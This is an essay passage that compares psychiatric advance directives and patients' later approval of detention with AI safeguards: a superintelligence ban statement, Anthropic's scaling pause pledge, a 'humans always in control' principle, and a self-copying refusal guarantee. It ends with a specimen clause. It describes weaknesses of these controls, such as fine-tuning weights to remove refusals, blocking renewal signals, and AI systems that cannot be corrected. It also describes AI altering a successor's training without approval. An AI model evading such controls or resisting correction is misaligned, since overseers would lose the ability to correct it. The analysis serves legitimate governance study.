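Parents make some irreversible choices for their children. They can consent to a baby's heart operation, for example, because she would die if they waited until she was 18 to let her decide. That reasoning wouldn't justify a contract fixing a newborn's career for life, because that choice can wait. A ban on AI control of nuclear weapons has a justification similar to the operation's, since later generations would have no chance to decide for themselves after a nuclear war. The question of AI property could usually wait, and when it can, the comparison supports leaving it to the people it affects.

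Even the strongest parental powers end when the child grows up. Successors will be children for about two decades and adults for perhaps six, but a permanent rule would treat them as children for life. An adult who lacks capacity has more influence than these successors would, because doctors in England must consider her past and present wishes, feelings and values when they judge her best interests. Founders could only guess at their successors' wishes.

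### Asking patients afterwards

Retrospective endorsement is a person's approval, given afterwards, of having been overridden. Psychiatrists have long hoped for it. *Coercion in psychiatric care* calls it the "thank you" test. Spinoza praised Ulysses for having the good sense to thank his comrades. Gerald Dworkin, whom Sun cites, argues that parents may restrict a child if they expect the child to recognise later that the restriction was wise.

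The most relevant evidence comes from the Maudsley Hospital in London, where researchers interviewed 200 newly admitted patients and found that 115 lacked the capacity to decide about their main treatment. They saw 94 of them again at discharge or after a month, whichever came first, retested their capacity, and then asked whether the right decisions had been made for them. Of the 35 who had regained capacity, 29 (83%) said yes, compared with 20 (41%) of the 49 who still lacked it and could answer. Only 37% of the 94 had regained capacity by then, so the review's figure of 83% for British inpatients who regain it within a month may be the approval rate, reported by mistake.

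Larger studies, which did not test capacity, found less approval:

| Who answered | When | Share who thought the compulsion was right |
|---|---|---|
| Maudsley patients with capacity again (35, of whom 21 had been detained) | Within about a month of admission | 83% |
| Maudsley patients still without capacity (49) | Within about a month of admission | 41% |
| Detained patients in 11 European countries (1,732) | One month after admission | 55% |
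| The same European study (1,497) | Three months after admission | 63% |
| Detained patients from 22 English hospitals (396) | One year after admission | 40% |

Patients' answers depend heavily on the wording and timing of the question. *Experiences of coercion amongst involuntary mental health care users in KwaZulu-Natal* reports that, on leaving, two-thirds of patients at two South African hospitals recognised the need for their stay, but only a little over a third were pleased about it. Approval doesn't always grow with time. In one group of 68 patients, the share who said their detention had been necessary fell from 72% at first to 60% a year after discharge. In the European study, approval rose in most countries but fell in Sweden, from 58% to 46%.

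Patients' later approval also varied with how staff had treated them. *Use of Coercive Measures during Involuntary Psychiatric Admission and Treatment Outcomes* (McLaughlin, Giacco and Priebe, 2016) reanalysed the data from ten of the European countries. After three months, 57.7% of the patients whom staff had medicated by force approved of their admission, compared with 64.6% of the others. The difference remained after the researchers allowed for symptoms and country, although this kind of study can't prove that the force caused it. In the English study, patients who were more satisfied with their treatment in the first week were more likely to approve of their admission a year later.

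All these percentages leave out many people. The English researchers identified 1,570 eligible patients and re-interviewed a quarter of them. The true approval rate could be anywhere from about 10%, if everyone they missed disapproved, to about 85%, if everyone they missed approved. The Maudsley result is more useful for judging Ulysses clauses, because it concerns people who had lost capacity and regained it, but it rests on only 35 patients. The researchers also warn that some may have approved because they hoped to go home sooner.

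*Feeling coerced during voluntary and involuntary psychiatric hospitalisation* combines findings from interview studies in which some patients saw their admission as necessary protection and others saw it as a violation of their autonomy. One patient compared admission to "a mother who takes over" when her child has nothing left. *Coercion in psychiatric care* describes a study in which 51% of detained patients said they had been violated as a person.

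These studies give psychiatrists reason to expect that many patients will later approve, especially those who recover their capacity, but they don't show that the patients consented. *Ethical issues related to restrictive practices for anorexia nervosa in young people* notes that later gratitude does not usually justify paternalism in medicine, though some writers make an exception for this illness, where treatment may save a young person's life. Sun asks how approval given on Thursday could make something consensual on Monday. The approval seems more useful as evidence that the doctors understood what the patient valued. The surveys could also have found that patients disapproved, and most of the English patients did not approve.

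Founders have no comparable evidence because there is nobody to ask yet. They must act before their successors can approve or disapprove, and a rule that ignores later disapproval would remain in force however many successors objected. Even if successors approved at the Maudsley rate, about one in six would not approve.

### Approval that the rule produced

Even if nearly all successors approved of a founders' rule, they might approve only because the rule shaped their views. Suppose the assembly's AI inspectors also run the schools. They teach that AI systems are tools, and no child ever meets one that owns anything. When pollsters ask these children fifty years later, 95% support the ban. The philosopher Bernard Williams argued that people's acceptance of a justification for power does not count if that power produced the acceptance. On his principle, the 95% support is very little evidence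 that the ban is legitimate.

Psychiatric treatment also changes the minds of the people who later judge it. An antipsychotic drug may be part of why a patient now thinks her detention was right. But she remembers many years before the illness and can compare her present views with the ones she held then. Her friends can say whether she seems like herself. Treatment also doesn't guarantee approval, since a third or more of patients in the larger studies disapproved when they went home.

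Taken too far, the objection would discredit everyone's values, because we all get them from somewhere. Most people who condemn slavery grew up in societies that had already abolished it, and we don't dismiss their opinion for that reason. They can read what slaveholders wrote in its defence, they know how their own schools teach the subject, and they still think abolition was right. Approval of the AI ban would be much better evidence if successors could study the strongest case against it, visit places without it, and learn how the founders had planned their education. If support fell from 95% to 50% among people who had done so, the original 95% would be weak evidence in the ban's favour.

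P can judge his clause against episodes in which nobody stepped in. Under a worldwide lock-in, successors could not visit any place without the ban, so they would judge the lock-in against a world they knew only from the inspectors' lessons.

Disapproval is harder to explain away. If schools, assistants and custom all support the ban and most people come to oppose it anyway, the founders' influence can't be the cause, although someone else's might be. Founders who took retrospective endorsement seriously would have to count that opposition against the ban and instruct the inspectors to accept an amendment.

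## Four AI safeguards put to the test

The assembly and its ban on AI property are a made-up example, and it was easy to make up one that fails. Real safeguards are harder to judge because their wording is often short and the people who wrote them were not trying to write a Ulysses clause. None of the sources on the four safeguards below applies the psychiatric conditions to them, so the verdicts are an extrapolation. A safeguard that fails the conditions may still be a good idea for other reasons.

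### A ban until scientists and the public agree

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, released its Statement on Superintelligence. Almost 65,000 people signed it that month. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) gives the full text, which calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it. Superintelligence here means AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks.

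The signatories can't bind anyone themselves, so they want governments to bind AI developers. A ban would also affect people who later want to build or use the banned systems. The signatories fear that companies racing each other will build something nobody can control. A race can impair judgement, so they partly fear a bad episode, but most of the danger they describe comes from the technology and would exist even if everyone were calm.

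The ban would start at once, without a trigger, so the wording about how it ends matters most. The signatories disagree about what they signed. The computer scientist Stuart Russell calls it "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, describes it as an unequivocal call for a global ban, not a temporary pause. Either could turn out to be right. The ban will have been a long pause if, say, scientists agree in 2035 that they can control superintelligence and the public accepts it. If that never happens, the ban will be permanent without anyone having decided that it should be.

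Scientists and the public would be the assessors, but the statement doesn't name a body to find out what they think. The institute's own poll shows why this matters. According to Hardin, 64% of Americans thought superintelligence should wait for scientific agreement that it is safe and controllable, and only 5% supported the current unregulated development. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, concluded that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". The poll doesn't show that, because someone can reject unregulated development and still want their country to develop superintelligence first.

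The two conditions also limit the public's power, because voters could keep the ban by withholding their approval but could not end it by themselves. Suppose that in 2060 80% of voters want to lift the ban and experts favour lifting it by 60 to 40. That split is hardly a broad consensus, so a minority of experts would keep the ban in place for everyone. In practice a legislature could still repeal it, because the signatories do not ask for AI to enforce it.

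They would probably reply that an expiry date makes no sense, since it would permit superintelligence on that date whether or not anyone could control it. They could add that losing control of AI might be irreversible and would leave later generations with no choices. These are good arguments for a long ban, but they are not reasons to avoid scheduled votes on whether to keep it.

### A pause that Anthropic could cancel

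In September 2023 Anthropic (2023) promised to pause scaling its models, or delay their release, "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply with the safety procedures" for the level of danger they had reached. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, it later described this promise as perhaps the most notable aspect of its policy.

This safeguard comes closest to self-binding, because the company bound itself, including its future managers. It also had the most carefully designed trigger. Anthropic aimed for its tests to give a warning at about a sixth of the effective compute (roughly, the training effort) at which it expected real danger, and it would run them each time effective compute grew fourfold. A model that only just passed one test would therefore face the next at about two-thirds of the dangerous level. If a test gave a warning and the protections were not ready,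 Anthropic would stop training and investigate, just as an early sign leads to an assessment in Gergel and Owen's model. If the warning was right, training would resume only once the protections were in place.

But Anthropic would make the assessment itself. Its board could also change the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the company's directors. The original text included the possibility of a "substantial loosening" of the restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that it threatened a global catastrophe.

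Karnofsky, who led the rewriting, says in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that he felt enormous pressure to find that Anthropic's models lacked the relevant abilities, because a finding that one had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have been extremely damaging to the company. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions. His admission supports the change he wanted, but it is still useful evidence because few companies would volunteer it. P would be under similar pressure if he had to assess his own mania.

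The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in February 2026 keeps some narrower promises. If Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead, which is when the temptation to hurry would be greatest. Anthropic will also delay if every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures and its own are weaker. It revised the policy four more times between April and July.

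Some people felt that Anthropic had broken its word. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalls employees saying that the policy was an explicit commitment and that outsiders should hold the company to it. thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some observers now consider AI companies' safety commitments worthless.

Karnofsky defends the change to the pledge by arguing that a company can spend a long time unable to show whether a risk is low or high. Anthropic added protections in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that one risk was low. More than nine months later, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He thinks some rivals would treat a unilateral pause in such circumstances as an opportunity, and that the public would see it as a false alarm. This is a serious argument, but the directors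 who had to approve the change were running a company competing in the AI race, so outsiders could not easily tell a considered change of mind from the kind of lapse the pledge was meant to prevent. In that respect the pledge was like a directive in Western Australia, which any change of mind cancels.

### Human control, always

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that "humans must always retain control over AI systems" (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). He fears a "dangerous tipping point" at which AI improves itself without human direction (Self, *Burnham*, 2026). He wants the G20, a group of large economies, to reach a deal in 2027 (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026).

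Under this principle, governments would bind themselves, the companies they regulate and everyone who comes later. It has no trigger, no named assessor and no end date, so it fails almost completely as a Ulysses clause. Yet it may be less dangerous to successors than the other proposals. An AI system that enforced the principle against the wishes of human voters would be breaking it, so governments would have to rely on laws and inspections, which later governments can change.

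Burnham could therefore argue that the principle protects successors' power to decide. Mill's argument about slavery supports him, since a generation that permanently handed control to AI would be giving up its children's freedom as well as its own. The argument is weaker against arrangements that people can reverse. Successors might want an AI system to settle small legal claims for five years, and whether they had kept "control" would depend on a definition that the negotiators have yet to write. The word "humans" is also loose, because a dictator who commanded every AI system would satisfy the principle.

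Nobody knows whether governments could keep such a promise. The Straits Times reports that Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests AI models for the government, sees "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems. Burnham also mentioned evidence that AI had assisted a cyberattack on the work and pensions ministry the week before. That is a good reason to improve security, but it is weak evidence that a tipping point is near, because attackers can use AI that isn't improving itself.

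He might also say that he was stating a principle and that diplomats will supply the details. That is fair, and any text the G20 agrees on will need to be tested separately.

### A guarantee that copies itself

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers a scenario in which the United States seems likely to develop AI powerful enough to overwhelm its rivals. A frightened rival might attack first. To prevent this, the United States could try to credibly promise not to threaten other countries' survival. One speculative method is to build AI systems that refuse to help anyone carry out an attack that would threaten another country's survival. But such a system might still help build a replacement that would agree to help. Patell and Guest therefore suggest that each system could also refuse to help build a successor that lacks the same guarantee.

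Today's American leaders would be binding later governments and the people who elect them. The episode they have in mind is unusually clear: a government that is peaceful now might become aggressive once it could dominate the world, because new people had taken office or because power had changed those already there. No government has been in that position, but their fear is at least a forecast about judgement.

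The AI system would refuse any request to attack another country or to build an unguarded successor. It would also decide which requests counted, and this would often be hard to tell. For example, a new material might improve both hospital scanners and missiles. Patell and Guest accept that the guarantee might have to cover inventions like this and could block a lot of useful research. If two countries voted to merge, a system that had learned to protect every state's survival might also refuse to help draft the treaty.

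Patell and Guest acknowledge fairly openly that the mechanism, if it worked, would have no end date and nobody could revoke it. They warn that people could use the same technique to lock in malicious or badly chosen principles. It would also suppress the ability to change an AI system's goals, which many researchers consider necessary for preventing accidents. They note that rivals might need reassurance only until the balance of power changed, so an end date could be suitable, although their succession rule doesn't include one.

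Defenders could argue convincingly that the rule protects other countries, and that a government has no right to destroy a neighbour even if its judgement is sound. That argument might justify a permanent ban on such attacks, but it does not justify letting an AI system decide forever what the ban covers.

### The verdicts

| Condition | Statement on Superintelligence | Anthropic's 2023 pledge | Burnham's principle | Self-copying guarantee |
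|---|---|---|---|---|
| The makers understand the rule and choose it freely | Partly: signing was voluntary, but governments would adopt the ban | Met: the company chose it and admitted what it could not yet define | Too early: negotiators have not agreed a text | Partly: fear of attack would be the motive, and rivals might press for more |
| The people bound are those who chose | Partly: later people are bound if the ban lasts | Mostly met: the company bound itself and its future managers | Not met: "always" includes everyone to come | Not met: later governments and voters are bound |
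| The makers foresee an episode of bad judgement | Partly: they fear a race, but mainly a technology | Partly: they feared unsafe models and left the temptation unstated | Not met: the tipping point concerns what AI can do | Mostly met: power may corrupt a government, though no case exists yet |
| Someone can observe the trigger | Partly: none is needed to start, but "broad" consensus has no measure | Mostly met: scheduled tests give early warning, though only for the next level of danger | Not met: the rule always applies | Partly: requests are visible, but their purpose may not be |
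| Only people unable to decide are overridden | Not met: careful developers are bound too | Not met: the tests examined models, not managers | Not met: capable successors could not give up control | Not met: the system refuses everyone |
| An independent body assesses | Partly: scientists and the public judge, but through no named body | Not met: Anthropic tested its own models | Not met: nobody is named | Not met: the AI system judges |
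| The power expires | Not met: the conditions may never hold | Partly: each pause could end, but the policy had no end date | Not met: "always" has no end | Not met: every new system inherits it |
| Capable people can revoke it, but not during the episode | Partly: legislatures could repeal it, even during a race | Not met: the board could change it, even during a race | Partly: later governments could change it, even during a race | Not met: nobody can revoke it |

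All four safeguards fail the condition about people unable to decide, because none includes a check on whether the people it overrides are judging badly. The reason that makes P's clause acceptable therefore cannot justify any of them.

### Too easy to drop or too hard to end

Patell and Guest use a simple game to show when a promise is believable. A strong country promises restraint, and its rival either attacks first, which hurts both sides, or waits. If the rival waits, the strong country can keep its promise and gain nothing. Or it can break its promise, gain *V* from dominance and pay a penalty *m*, such as a damaged reputation. An aggressive country will keep its word only if:

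*m* ≥ *V*

If dominance is worth 100 to a country and the penalty for breaking its promise is 30, breaking the promise leaves it 70 better off. Spending 30 in advance to look sincere doesn't help, because that money is gone either way and breaking the promise still brings in 100. Patell and Guest conclude that ordinary reputational penalties are probably too small when dominance could be worth so much.

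They don't apply the game to companies, but it seems to fit Anthropic's pledge. The prize was a place among the leading developers, and the penalty was mostly criticism. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Karnofsky doesn't believe that any leading company will slow down significantly because of such a policy. OpenAI's halt to one kind of training in 2026 comes closest to a counterexample, but it lasted only two weeks. The penalty may also shrink over time, because once one company has withdrawn a pledge, people expect less of the next pledge.

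The self-copying guarantee removes the option of breaking the promise, however large the gain. That would make the promise believable, but it would also bind people who had good reasons to change it. The guarantee might not last either. If each system had a 99% chance of passing it on intact, it would have about a 37% chance of surviving 100 generations. After earlier systems had refused reformers who only wanted to correct a mistake, a copying error might free a government that wanted to attack its neighbours.

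With present methods, the guarantee would hardly bind because it would be too easy to remove. Patell and Guest note that anyone with access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can easily undo training that makes it refuse requests. A technical advance could make the guarantee impossible for anyone to remove.

P's clause avoids both problems because someone else decides when he is well enough to cancel it. A company could do something similar by delaying any withdrawal of a safety pledge for a year unless outside reviewers approved it sooner. Anthropic has already described suitable reviewers. Neither they nor their organisation may have a financial interest in the company, and the reviewers may not have family or romantic ties to anyone there. But the company asks them only to comment on its risk reports, and its board still approves changes to the policy.

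### A specimen clause

The new draft clause below combines parts of all four safeguards. It takes the feared episode from Burnham, the early warning from Anthropic's pledge, the demand for human agreement from the Statement, and the rule about successor systems from Patell and Guest. The numbers are illustrative. A dagger marks each paragraph that still falls short of a condition.

1. Adoption.† The legislatures of the signing countries adopt this clause after at least a year of public debate. It binds AI developers in those countries.
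2. Episode.† The clause is for a period in which developers, afraid of falling behind, let AI systems train more capable successors faster than people can check the work.
3. Triggers. An assessment begins if an AI system changes the training of a more capable successor without a named person's approval, or if a developer skips a safety test it promised to run.
4. Precaution. The AI systems involved stop work on that successor for up to 14 days. All other work continues.
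5. Assessment.† Within those 14 days, five reviewers drawn by lot from a public list of experts decide whether the people in charge can still understand and check what they are approving. Reviewers may have no financial interest in an AI developer and no close ties to its staff. No AI system may vote.
6. Duration. If the people in charge can't do this, the stop continues until reviewers find that they can, but for no more than 90 further days. A new panel may extend it once, by up to 90 days.
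7. Expiry. The clause lapses after ten years. The legislatures may renew it for up to ten years at a time.
8. Revocation. A majority of the legislatures may end the clause at any time with 60 days' notice. No AI system may judge, delay or ignore their decision.
9. Successor systems.† An AI system that helps to build another must pass on the whole clause, including paragraphs 7 and 8. A system applies the clause only while it holds a current yearly notice from the signing countries.
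10. Review. After each stop, the reviewers publish their evidence. A year later they ask the developer's staff whether the stop was right, and publish the answers before any vote on renewal.

The first dagger is there because the clause would bind some people who had no say in it. In the earlier simple model, by the time the clause expired, a sixth of the electorate would have come of age since it was adopted. These new voters could vote for the legislators who decide on renewal, but people in countries that had not signed would have no say, even if the stops affected them.

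The description of the episode falls short because nobody has lived through one yet. A ten-year term helps a little, since the first few stops would give the legislatures some experience to use in deciding whether to renew.

The reviewers would assess a whole team, so a careful engineer who fully understood the new system would have to stop along with everyone else. It is also unclear how often two panels would agree. Cairns and colleagues' interviewers had a standard set of questions for patients, but no such set exists for deciding whether a team can still check its AI. The signing countries could measure agreement by having two panels assess the same cases separately.

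Paragraph 9 has the most serious weakness, because Patell and Guest regard making AI systems reliably refuse certain requests as an unsolved technical problem. With the yearly notice, a system that loses the expiry date through a copying error will at least stop applying the clause when the notices stop. But blocking a signal is often easier than forging one, as Patell and Guest point out about a related mechanism, so a developer that wanted to avoid the clause might try to block the notice. That risk seems acceptable for a temporary stop on training, which legislatures could restore. A rule against launching nuclear weapons would be safer if it continued until the AI systems received an authenticated order to end it.

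An automatic penalty with an end date has a precedent in the 2015 United Nations resolution on Iran's nuclear programme, which Patell and Guest cite. If a party to the agreement complained of serious non-compliance, sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in August 2025, less than two months before it was due to expire. But any permanent member could veto a vote to keep sanctions lifted, so a single country could in effect bring them back. By contrast, a stop under the specimen clause ends after 14 days unless a panel decides to continue it.

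The clause also does nothing about developers in countries that have not signed. A developer could lose up to 194 days to a single stop, which might be long enough for a foreign rival to overtake it. Karnofsky's objection to unilateral pauses would then apply to the countries that had signed. They could reduce the problem by agreeing that the clause takes effect only once every country with a leading AI developer has joined. Negotiators took that approach with the 1996 nuclear test ban treaty, which has never come into force because it first requires ratification by 44 named countries, and some have not ratified it.
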